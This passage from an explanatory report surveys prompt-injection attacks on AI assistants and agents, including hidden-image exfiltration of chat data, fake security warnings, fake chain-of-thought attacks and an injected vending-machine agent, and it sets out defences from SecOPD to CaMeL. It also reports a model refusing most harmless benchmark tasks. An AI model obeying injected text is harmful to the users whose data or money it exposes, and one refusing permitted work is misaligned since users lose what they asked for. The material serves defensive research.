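The image leak was an early problem for chat products, and Microsoft was one of the first vendors to deal with it. *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how text on a web page, even in a comment or an advertisement, could take control of the assistant when a user discussed that page with it. In his demonstration, the text took control of Bing Chat immediately, but the leak came two turns later. Bing Chat then wrote an image whose address contained a short summary of the page and the chat, along with a secret from the page. The browser sent all this to Rehberger's server without the user clicking anything.

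Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it was fixed. His earlier attacks no longer worked, and he noticed that the page now had a CSP that allowed images from only a few trusted Bing servers, which the product still needed for tasks such as creating pictures. He concluded that the policy was at least part of the fix, but he didn't know the full details. The policy alone would have blocked the request to his server even if the model had still written the image.

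Other products had the same flaw. By the end of 2024, Rehberger had reported it in at least eleven, including ChatGPT, Claude and several from Google, and he called it one of the most common security flaws in LLM applications.

Some fixes covered only part of a product. OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT, but in December 2023 Rehberger found that the mobile apps were still vulnerable. The Mac desktop app, released in 2024, also lacked the check at first. A website's CSP has a similar gap because it applies only to the page in the browser, so a separate app that fetches images with its own code needs its own control.

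A more recent test suggests that developers still can't rely on safe defaults. Dify is an open-source platform that organisations use to build chatbots. In December 2025, veganmosfet tested a chatbot made from one of Dify's templates (*Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*). The chatbot answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and the researcher had hidden an instruction in one of them. When a user asked about a certain subject, the chatbot retrieved that document and included an image in its reply with the user's name in the image's address. Dify's frontend displayed images from any site and had no CSP for them by default, so the name reached the researcher's server.

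Dify also had trouble with charts and diagrams, which need more than a basic sanitiser because separate software turns their text into graphics. In March 2026, *XSS in Dify could lead to Workspace Takeover* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported that a chart in a chat could run a script, which might let an attacker take over a workspace if its owner viewed the chat log. The flaw affected only self-hosted installations with a blank CSP. Dify fixed it in version 1.13.0, and veganmosfet advised organisations to set a policy as well as upgrade.

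A separate advisory, Dify's *Stored XSS in chat* (2026), reports that Dify had set its diagram software to a "loose" security level, which allowed unsafe content to run when someone opened a shared chat. Dify fixed this in version 1.11.2. In both cases, the dangerous markup came from a trusted component that drew pictures. A developer who sanitises only the ordinary text of an answer would miss it, but a strict `script-src` could still stop the script.

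Even ChatGPT, the best-known chat product, has displayed outside content fairly freely. In May 2026, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* described what happened when a user asked it to summarise a web page containing injected instructions. ChatGPT's website displayed images from the attacker's server and made the attacker's links clickable in the answer, without showing where they came from. Each image request gave the attacker the user's network address, browser type and the exact time ChatGPT produced the answer.

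This leak is milder than the one in Bing Chat. The attacker had chosen the image's address in advance, and Permiso, a security company, didn't show that private text from the conversation could get out the same way. The leak could still confirm that a particular person had read a particular page. Permiso reported the problem in late April and was told that nobody could reproduce it. A more detailed report in May was labelled "duplicate". When eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* appeared, OpenAI did not seem to have fixed the problem.

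### What these controls leave open

A CSP can fail to stop a leak when a server on its allowed list accepts data from anyone. Willison described such a case in January 2026. The email company Superhuman allowed its assistant to display images from a Google server that also hosts Google Forms. An email with injected instructions got the assistant to write an image address that submitted the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the problem quickly. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by allowing only a certain folder on a server, but W3C's rules make the browser ignore the folder restriction after a redirect. Keeping images on a server that does nothing else is better.

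Browser rules also can't govern requests from the application's own servers, such as those made by the mail and page-fetching tools in Thacker's examples. Link previews can cause a similar leak when an assistant posts its answers in a workplace chat. Slack, Discord and Teams automatically visit a link to preview the page, so the stranger may receive the data even if nobody clicks. Rehberger recommends switching off previews for the model's output. Otherwise, the developer has to check addresses on the server before the assistant posts anything.

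False text is harder to deal with. In Permiso's tests, ChatGPT wrote a normal summary and then added a fake warning that someone had signed in to the user's account from a new device. One version included a link, and another included a QR code to scan with a phone, where any protection on the computer would not apply.

A sanitiser could remove the link, and a strict `img-src` could block the QR code if it came from an unknown server. But neither control would block ordinary text, so the warning could still include a telephone number for the user to call. The user would have to recognise the warning as false, unless the model had refused to write it.

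## The case for fixing it in the model

If ChatGPT had ignored the injected instructions, it would not have written the fake sign-in warning. A fix in the model works before there is any output to filter, so it can prevent harms that have no sink for a developer to close, such as a misleading summary or the missed security alert that Thacker treats as an exception.

A more resistant model also helps protect every application that switches to it, even if the developer has never heard of prompt injection. Fixes in applications spread more slowly. Rehberger reported the image leak in at least eleven products, and each vendor had to fix its own. The flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web also suggests how much the model can matter, because attackers could exploit it only when the agent used certain models.

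Most application developers couldn't do this work themselves. They typically pay to use a model on the maker's servers and can't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who runs an open-weight model can train it further, but this takes suitable examples, computing power and enough expertise to avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

Model-level fixes also suit tasks in which outside text has to influence what the agent does. For example, a coding agent can't install a program by following its documentation if a rule forbids it to follow any instructions in files. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and found that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress outside text, then fail when a task needs it. In their experiments, some defences that restricted the agent's actions tripled the cost of running it or made it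 refuse complex tasks. Ordinary code can record where an instruction came from but can't easily judge whether following it would serve the user's request, which a well-trained model might be able to do.

### Separating instructions from data

Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, teaches a model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's request, and both over tool results. For example, if a shop's system prompt limits its assistant to questions about orders, the model should decline when a customer tells it to forget about orders and write an essay. It should still answer in French if the customer asks, because that doesn't conflict with the system prompt.

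The training is a form of fine-tuning, in which the model maker trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of these defences take an ordinary task, insert a simulated injection into the untrusted part and train the model to give a secure answer. At each step, the training program measures how likely the model was to write that answer and adjusts the weights to make it more likely.

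StruQ, a 2025 method whose name is short for "structured queries", comes close to the interface with two slots that Willison wanted in 2022. It works as follows:

1. The application puts the trusted request in one slot and the untrusted text in another, with reserved markers to separate them.
2. The trainers prepare examples in which the data slot sometimes contains an instruction.
3. They fine-tune the model to respond only to the instruction slot and to use the data slot as material for the answer.

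The fine-tuning targets the failure that Willison saw in GPT-3's two slots. But it doesn't give the guarantee that a parameterised query does, because the model has only learned to treat the slots differently.

An attacker can also try to forge the markers. The application can remove exact copies from incoming text, but a model may still respond to near-copies. Peng and colleagues tested this with tokens whose embeddings were close to those of the real markers. These attacks succeeded on 99% of test examples against an undefended model, so a developer can't rely on filtering alone.

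### Learning from pairs of answers

Fine-tuning on good answers shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. SecAlign, also from 2025, teaches both through preference training. Each training example has an input containing an injection, a preferred answer that ignores the injection and a rejected answer that obeys it.

Suppose the user asks for a one-sentence summary of an email. The email offers discounted office chairs, and the trainers have added to it a request for a poem about the sea. The preferred answer is "A supplier is offering discounted office chairs", and the rejected answer is a poem.

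Meta SecAlign, a later version that keeps untrusted text in a separate message, uses an objective called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training adjusts the model to minimise this loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [π(y⁺ | p) / π₀(y⁺ | p)] − log [π(y⁻ | p) / π₀(y⁻ | p)]

Here p is the input with the injection, y⁺ is the summary and y⁻ is the poem. The model being trained gives an answer y the probability π(y | p), and a frozen copy of the original model gives it π₀(y | p). Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the summary and away from the poem. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the shift.

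Before training, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and some training has made the summary twice as likely as it was originally and the poem a thousandth as likely. Δ is then log 2 + log 1000, or about 7.6, so σ(βΔ) is about 0.68 and the loss is about 0.38. As Δ grows, the program makes smaller adjustments, so it changes the model less for pairs the model already handles well.

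DPO's weakness is that it compares whole answers, while a model often obeys both the user and the injected instruction in the same answer. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the user asked for an explanation of a term, and the data contained a passage about biodiversity with a request to add a sentence about winter. The model trained with Meta SecAlign explained biodiversity correctly and then added the sentence. Such an answer is mostly good, so it fits neither the preferred nor the rejected answer in a training pair.

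### Scoring each token

SecOPD, which Peng and colleagues published in August 2026, deals with mixed answers by scoring every token separately. It uses a fact that is available only during training: the trainers inserted the injection themselves, so they also have the clean version of the input. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer to the input with the injection.
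2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, receives the clean input and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens.
3. The program gives each token a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. It adjusts the student to make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

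In the biodiversity example, if both models give a word in the explanation a probability of 0.6, its score is zero. At the start of the sentence about winter, the student might give the next word a probability of 0.9, while the teacher, whose input doesn't include the request for that sentence, gives it 0.0001. The score is then about −9.1, which strongly discourages the student from writing that word. Once the sentence has begun, the teacher can also predict how it continues, so most of the penalty falls where the answer starts to follow the injection.

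The researchers trained versions of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, with each method on the same 19,000 examples. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which another model judges whether a whole answer follows the injection. To measure resistance on SEP, a set of text tasks with injected requests, they trained an attacking model, PISmith, against each version. They also tested the versions with a fixed style of attack on AgentDojo, a simulated set of banking, travel, Slack and office tools.

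| Training | SEP: share of 1,024 examples in which at least one of ten adaptive attacks worked | AgentDojo: share of 949 test cases in which the fixed attack worked | Average score on seven tests of ordinary ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

The drop from 94.0% to 9.0% is large, and the comparison is more convincing because two of SecOPD's researchers also worked on Meta SecAlign. The drop suggests that earlier failures were partly due to poor training methods, not just a limit of language models. But the adaptive attacks covered only text answers. On AgentDojo, the only test with tools, SecOPD was barely better than Meta SecAlign and worse than GRPO, though GRPO also made the model less capable. The rule for counting successes on SEP was also strict,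 requiring three positive verdicts from each of two judging models.

The method also assumes that the application can mark which text the model should trust. Peng and colleagues say the method can't protect an agent that must work this out from context. This weakens the argument from context-dependent tasks, because a model trained to ignore every instruction in the data slot may have the same trouble with program documentation that a rigid rule has.

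SecOPD also trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of an attack may therefore find none, even when the model has resisted one.

### Training against an automated attacker

The methods so far use injections that researchers prepared in advance, which may not resemble what a determined attacker would write. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a way to produce harder examples. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while training a varied group of models to resist attacks.

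Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes the response and tries again. Training rewards it for causing a genuine failure, and rewards the defending model for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a model could avoid every injection by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to earn its reward.

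OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, which it released in the summer of 2026. It had used earlier versions of the attacker on every production model since GPT-5.3. One of those versions discovered a class of attack called "fake chain-of-thought", in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The discovery fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify reasoning largely by how it sounds. OpenAI's result suggests that training can reduce this confusion without removing it.

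GPT-Red seems to be a better attacker than most people. OpenAI tested it on scenarios recreated from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

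The vending machine attack also shows the limits of such training. OpenAI responded by testing new safeguards for the agent, even though the research was about making models more resistant.

### Marking and scanning untrusted text

Application developers who can't retrain a model can still help it recognise untrusted text by marking that text in the prompt. For example, the application might put a distinctive marker before and after each email and tell the model, in the system prompt, to treat everything between the markers as information. Spotlighting, a 2024 method, either uses markers or encodes the text in another form. A capable model can still read encoded text, but an injected instruction no longer looks like the instructions around it. Other methods repeat or reinforce the user's request so that the injected text isn't the last thing the model reads.

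Marking adds little overhead and works with models that the developer can't change. But Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTSYS* that methods of this kind, like defensive training, are still subject to the model's weaknesses. They add that getting better at following instructions has often made models more susceptible to injected ones. Markers give the model better evidence about where text came from, but its training determines whether it acts on that evidence.

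An input classifier works outside the main model altogether. Its developers collect examples of clean and injected text and train a model, often a small one, to tell them apart. In an email assistant, the process might look like this:

1. The application splits each incoming email into passages.
2. The classifier gives each passage a score for how likely it is to contain an injection.
3. If a score is above a chosen threshold, the application withholds the email, removes the passage or warns the user.
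4. The main model receives whatever remains.

The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day, of which five contain injections. A classifier that catches every injection and wrongly flags only 1% of clean emails would produce about 100 false alarms for five real ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more injections through. Email makes the task harder because it is full of legitimate requests to the reader, such as "please send the report by Friday", which the classifier has to distinguish from instructions to the model.

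Removing only the suspicious passage makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets a summary of the rest. Another approach, MELON, checks the agent's behaviour instead of the text. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still tries to make similar tool calls, the outside text is probably driving them. This can catch an injection that looks harmless, but it requires running the agent twice.

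When a new attack appears, a company can update a classifier faster than it can retrain a model. But classifiers have the problem Willison raised in 2022, because an attacker who can influence the text can try to fool both the classifier and the model it protects. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts marking and classifiers as controls around the agent, not as improvements to the model. Both methods can reduce the number of injections that reach the model or succeed against it, but neither is guaranteed to stop the next one.

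### How resistant the labs say their models are

OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates for their models, but the numbers are easy to misread. Some count single attempts, while others count scenarios in which at least one of many attempts worked. Some test the model alone, while others include classifiers and other safeguards. The main results from 2026 are these:

| Model | Test and attacker | What the rate counts | Other safeguards | Attack success rate |
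| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, with GPT-Red | Single attempts | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests | Single attempts | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking | Single attempts | Off | 17.8% |
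| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same test | At least one success in 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same test | At least one success in 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an adaptive attacking tool from Gray Swan | Single attempts | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same test | Single attempts | On | 2.09% |

OpenAI's figures show rapid progress. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which is the 0.21% failure rate in the table. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so that test has almost no room left to measure improvement.

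Astra did worse on the Gray Swan attacks, which covered coding, tool use and computer control. The attacks succeeded at least once in 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 0.21% rate from OpenAI's own test, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts if each were independent, so the extra attempts explain only part of the difference. OpenAI trained Astra with the same general method it uses for its internal test, so that test may favour the model. But Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held before Astra's release, so nobody had revised them to work against it.

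A company's models don't all benefit equally either. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family as Astra, scored 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both models took the same test, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on what the agent was doing. As VentureBeat reported, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without other safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that rate. This suggests that the model was very weak in some scenarios and highly resistant in others, so an average is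 a poor guide to the risk in any particular product.

The newer Opus 4.8 also resisted attacks much better in coding than in the browser. VentureBeat later reported that Gray Swan's adaptive tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards on. That is worse than Opus 4.6's perfect coding result, but the attacks may not have been the same. For the browser tests, Anthropic had professional testers attack the model in 129 web environments that it hadn't used in training.

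In June, Digital Applied (2026) gave a coding figure of 0.41% for the newer Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts in each scenario. It compared this with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, which was measured with safeguards on, so the 0.41% probably was too. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for selected users, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

These numbers don't directly predict how often a product will fail. The everyday rate is far lower because most emails contain no attack, but an attacker can try many times and choose the product where the model is weakest. An agent may also reread the same injection at every later step of a task. Wen and colleagues measured this with an undefended agent on four-step tasks. Injections that arrived in the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

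### How far to rely on the model

The labs don't treat trained resistance as sufficient. OpenAI says it will continue to train against automated attackers "alongside human and third-party red-teaming, layered safeguards, and real-time monitoring". It expects each generation of attacker to find new weaknesses, and it can then train the next model against them. It also has a Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests regardless of the model's output.

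Anthropic's practice supports the same conclusion. It reports results with and without safeguards, and Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to check actions before they run. The Opus 4.8 results show why, since the added safeguards cut the attack success rate in that test from 7.03% to 2.09%, a drop of about 70%.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues explain why training may never be enough. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, argue that security normally depends on a small set of components that always enforce a rule, such as a browser's content security policy. A model trained never to do something avoids it only with some probability, which depends on the input and its context, so an attacker can search for inputs on which the training fails. The researchers consider it difficult, perhaps impossible,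 to build a provable defence on such a model, though they still recommend more resistant models as one layer.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They present SecOPD's results as a challenge to the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure", and their figures show that better training can achieve much more than earlier methods. But they advise developers to keep input filters, limits on actions and minimal access to tools. Independent adaptive attacks have broken many earlier model-level defences, and they expect that future attacks may break theirs.

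A developer who relies on the model also has to recheck it after each update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found lower resistance to jailbreaks in the models it released in November, so it adjusted their refusals. This shows that trained resistance can weaken from one version to the next, even when the application around the model hasn't changed. It doesn't show that the models became more vulnerable to injected emails, because in a jailbreak users try to get forbidden help for themselves.

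## The case for restricting what the model can reach and do

A developer can also assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and limit what attackers gain by restricting which data the model can read, which tools it can use and what it can pass to those tools. These restrictions apply before an answer reaches a web page. Unlike browser rules, they also cover emails, payments and files that never pass through the browser.

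### The lethal trifecta

In 2025, Willison named three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls the combination the lethal trifecta. If any of the three is missing, an injection can't steal data. The inbox assistant has all three, and the company could remove any of them:

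| Feature removed | How the company could do it | What the employee loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | Keep messages with security codes and other secrets out of the assistant's reach | Help with those messages |
| Untrusted content | Give the assistant only mail that colleagues wrote | Summaries of mail from customers and suppliers |
| Outside communication | Remove the mail tool, and block images, links and web requests to unknown servers | Automatic replies and web searches |

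Willison found that vendors usually fix a reported leak by closing the channel that let the data out. This makes commercial sense, because people buy an email assistant to read private mail from all kinds of senders. But an agent can have many such channels, and the vendor has to find them all.

Users can also create the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers, none of whom can prevent a dangerous mixture. Sometimes a single tool has all three features. GitHub's MCP server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish what it read by proposing a code change.

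The trifecta tests only for data theft, but an agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do harm without sending any data out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a broader principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

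### Privileges that drop with the text

In the NCSC's advice, David C writes that developers should consider what would happen if an attacker had direct access to any tool the model can call. He wants them to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit the system's actions, not just on keeping malicious text away from the model.

He also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the company can't read its payroll messages or send mail from an employee's account, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to do either.

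The inbox assistant could follow this rule by summarising each message in a separate model call that has no tools and includes no other mail. The payroll code would then never be in the same context window as the hidden paragraph. The stranger could still spoil the summary of the sales pitch, but could not learn anything from it.

The rule is harder to follow when a task needs both kinds of text. If the employee asks whether the stranger's offer is cheaper than the company's current contract, the model has to read both together. The application could allow this but remove every way to send data out until the model finishes and the software clears its context.

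Such limits work better when developers enforce them in code than when they write them into the prompt. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that received malicious instructions in error messages from another team's software. General security warnings in the prompt gave little protection. Explicit bans on certain operations reduced the attacks substantially, but the agents then refused many legitimate tasks.

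Once the restrictions are in place, David C also suggests logging tool calls and investigating the ones that fail, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection.

### Six designs for limited agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security with today's kind of language model. They ask instead what useful agents developers can build if they accept some limits, and describe six designs:

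| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can't affect the model, but a malicious user can influence which listed action it picks |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content that those calls pass on |
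| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads that text and has no tools | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools, and separate models without tools process the text | Change the values that the program handles |
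| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model sees the results of a search | Influence the search itself |

In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits in advance to reading the calendar and sending one email to the manager's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another tool call, but it can rewrite the email's entire text.

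Map-reduce gives tighter control when each document needs only a very simple answer. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to get it included, but could have achieved the same by sending a fake invoice.

Email assistants need a design that can handle free text, because a summary can't be a yes or no. For these assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute. Willison (2023) introduced the dual LLM design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In this design, the planning model refers to untrusted text only by a label, such as "email summary 1", and ordinary software replaces the label with the text before displaying or sending it.

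### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on Willison's design and fixes a flaw in it. Willison's planning model receives no untrusted text, but it may have to use a value that the reading model extracted from such text. If an attacker can get the reading model to return the wrong email address, the planning model will send a private document there. Willison (2025) accepts this criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

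CaMeL tracks where each value came from, in the following steps:

1. A planner, which sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a format that the program specifies, such as an email address.
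4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. These record the value's source and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The planner needs to be a capable model, but the quarantined one can be smaller, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that the quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planner would then never see the user's mail.

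Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen described as offering strong guarantees without relying on more AI. It guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program or get a value past a policy that correctly forbids it.

### The inbox assistant under CaMeL

When the employee asks for the morning summary, the planner writes a program that fetches the new messages, passes them to the quarantined model to summarise and displays the result. The hidden paragraph may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send mail. The planner could have added a step that sends mail, but the employee didn't ask for that and the planner never receives the hidden paragraph.

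The quarantined model can still add an image to the summary and put the payroll code in the image's address. The developer has to either treat the display as a sink with its own policy that refuses outside images, or rely on the page's content security policy.

A request that really does involve sending mail is a better test. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to forward the payroll report to Dana in accounts, whose address is somewhere in this morning's mail. The planner might write this:

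```
messages = get_new_messages()
report = find_attachment(messages, "payroll report")
address = ask_reader("Find Dana's email address", messages)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

This time, the hidden paragraph gives the stranger's address as Dana's. The function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which returns the address from that paragraph. It is a valid email address, so it passes the format check. With a plain dual LLM, the software would send the report to the stranger, because the plan is to forward it to the extracted address.

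CaMeL's interpreter has tagged the address as coming from the morning's messages, which include the stranger's. The company's policy for `send_email` allows only recipients in the staff directory unless the employee approves. The stranger's address isn't in the directory, so the interpreter either blocks the email or prompts the employee for approval first.

The policy would treat Dana the same way if she were an outside accountant who had never written before. Somebody has to decide in advance which recipients to trust, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that writing and maintaining such policies is a burden. Willison is nervous about leaving this to users. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system in Amazon's cloud.

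### FIDES and Progent

Two other designs from 2025 restrict the agent without making it write a whole program first. FIDES attaches two labels to data, one for how confidential it is and one for how trustworthy. Its planner alternates between planning and using tools, and the planner's context takes on the combined labels of everything it has read (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). Code then checks each tool call against those labels. Once the planner has read the stranger's email, its context counts as untrusted, and the code blocks any tool that requires trusted input. This is close to the rule David C recommends.

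Girrens and Wang compare this label system with CaMeL's tags. The tags can express more detailed rules, for example that only two named people may receive a document. But their protection depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly, whereas a label system applies the same rule everywhere.

Progent works more like a list of permissions. It checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values, and it can update the rules during the task. This is easier to add to an existing agent, but Progent doesn't track where a value came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a recipient called Lily who appears in both the user's legitimate tasks and an attack. If Lily is on the allowlist, the attack succeeds, and if she isn't, the legitimate tasks fail.

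### Network limits and user approval

A policy on tools covers only what passes through those tools. A coding agent that can run any command has many ways to contact a server, so it also needs a limit on its network connections. The developer can run the agent on an isolated machine and let it connect only to servers on an allowlist, such as the company's code store. This limit also applies to any program the agent writes. But the agent can still send data out through a permitted server that accepts data from anyone, as in the Superhuman case.

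Agents that operate a web browser are harder to restrict, because their tools are clicks and keystrokes. A rule about where an agent may click means little unless you know what the button does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its policy to the messages the browser sends to websites, where the effect of a click is clearer. In their example, an agent that has to comment on one GitLab issue needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it shouldn't be able to reach anything else in the user's account.

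Nobody can write that policy until the user has stated the task, and the next request may need a different policy. By then the agent may already have untrusted text in its context, so it can't safely choose its new permissions. The simplest answer is to clear the context between tasks, but this also discards the information the agent has gathered.

Thacker suggests that developers restrict tools that fetch pages to addresses the user supplied, so that the model can't add data to an address. Anthropic found that letting the tool follow links weakens this rule. Even if the model can't alter a link, the attacker can see which one the agent chose, and a series of choices can spell out private data.

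When a fixed rule would block too much, the application can ask the user to approve an action. The evidence suggests developers shouldn't rely on users' approval. In Anthropic's study, fewer than one in seven paid testers refused the dangerous command. People might take more care with their own data, but real users also see far more routine requests.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and CaMeL's creators list user fatigue among its limitations. Even experts have lapses, and Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. Human error was one of the weaknesses in two of the 11 attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse, one on ChatGPT's Operator agent and one called AI ClickFix.

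Approval requests are more useful when they are rare and specific. CaMeL doesn't need approval to email a colleague in the directory. When it does need approval, the request could show the employee that "Dana's" address appeared in an email from an unknown sender, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from. That detail gives the employee a reason to stop, which a general question about whether to send the email does not.

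### How much work the agent still completes

These restrictions stop some legitimate tasks as well as attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured this for CaMeL and Progent on the banking, Slack and travel tasks in AgentDojo. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with newer models on two benchmarks in which a main agent delegates work to others. MultiAgentDojo is their adaptation of AgentDojo, and AssetOpsBench consists of industrial maintenance tasks. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL. The table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

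| Benchmark | Model | No restriction | CaMeL | Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, three of four task groups | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| The same | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% |
| The same | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 63.2% |
| MultiAgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | Not tested |
| MultiAgentDojo | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | Not tested |
| MultiAgentDojo | Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | Not tested |
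| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | Not tested |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | Not tested |

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed far more than Progent does in these tests, but the reduction is smaller with stronger models. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, and GPT-5.5 completed about 15% fewer. Fable 5's results there are hard to interpret because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

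Most of the failures happened because the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If an ordinary agent opens a message and finds it needs another file, it can fetch it, but under CaMeL it can do so only if the planner anticipated the need. The planner also needs to know what each tool's output will look like, so developers have to document that in advance.

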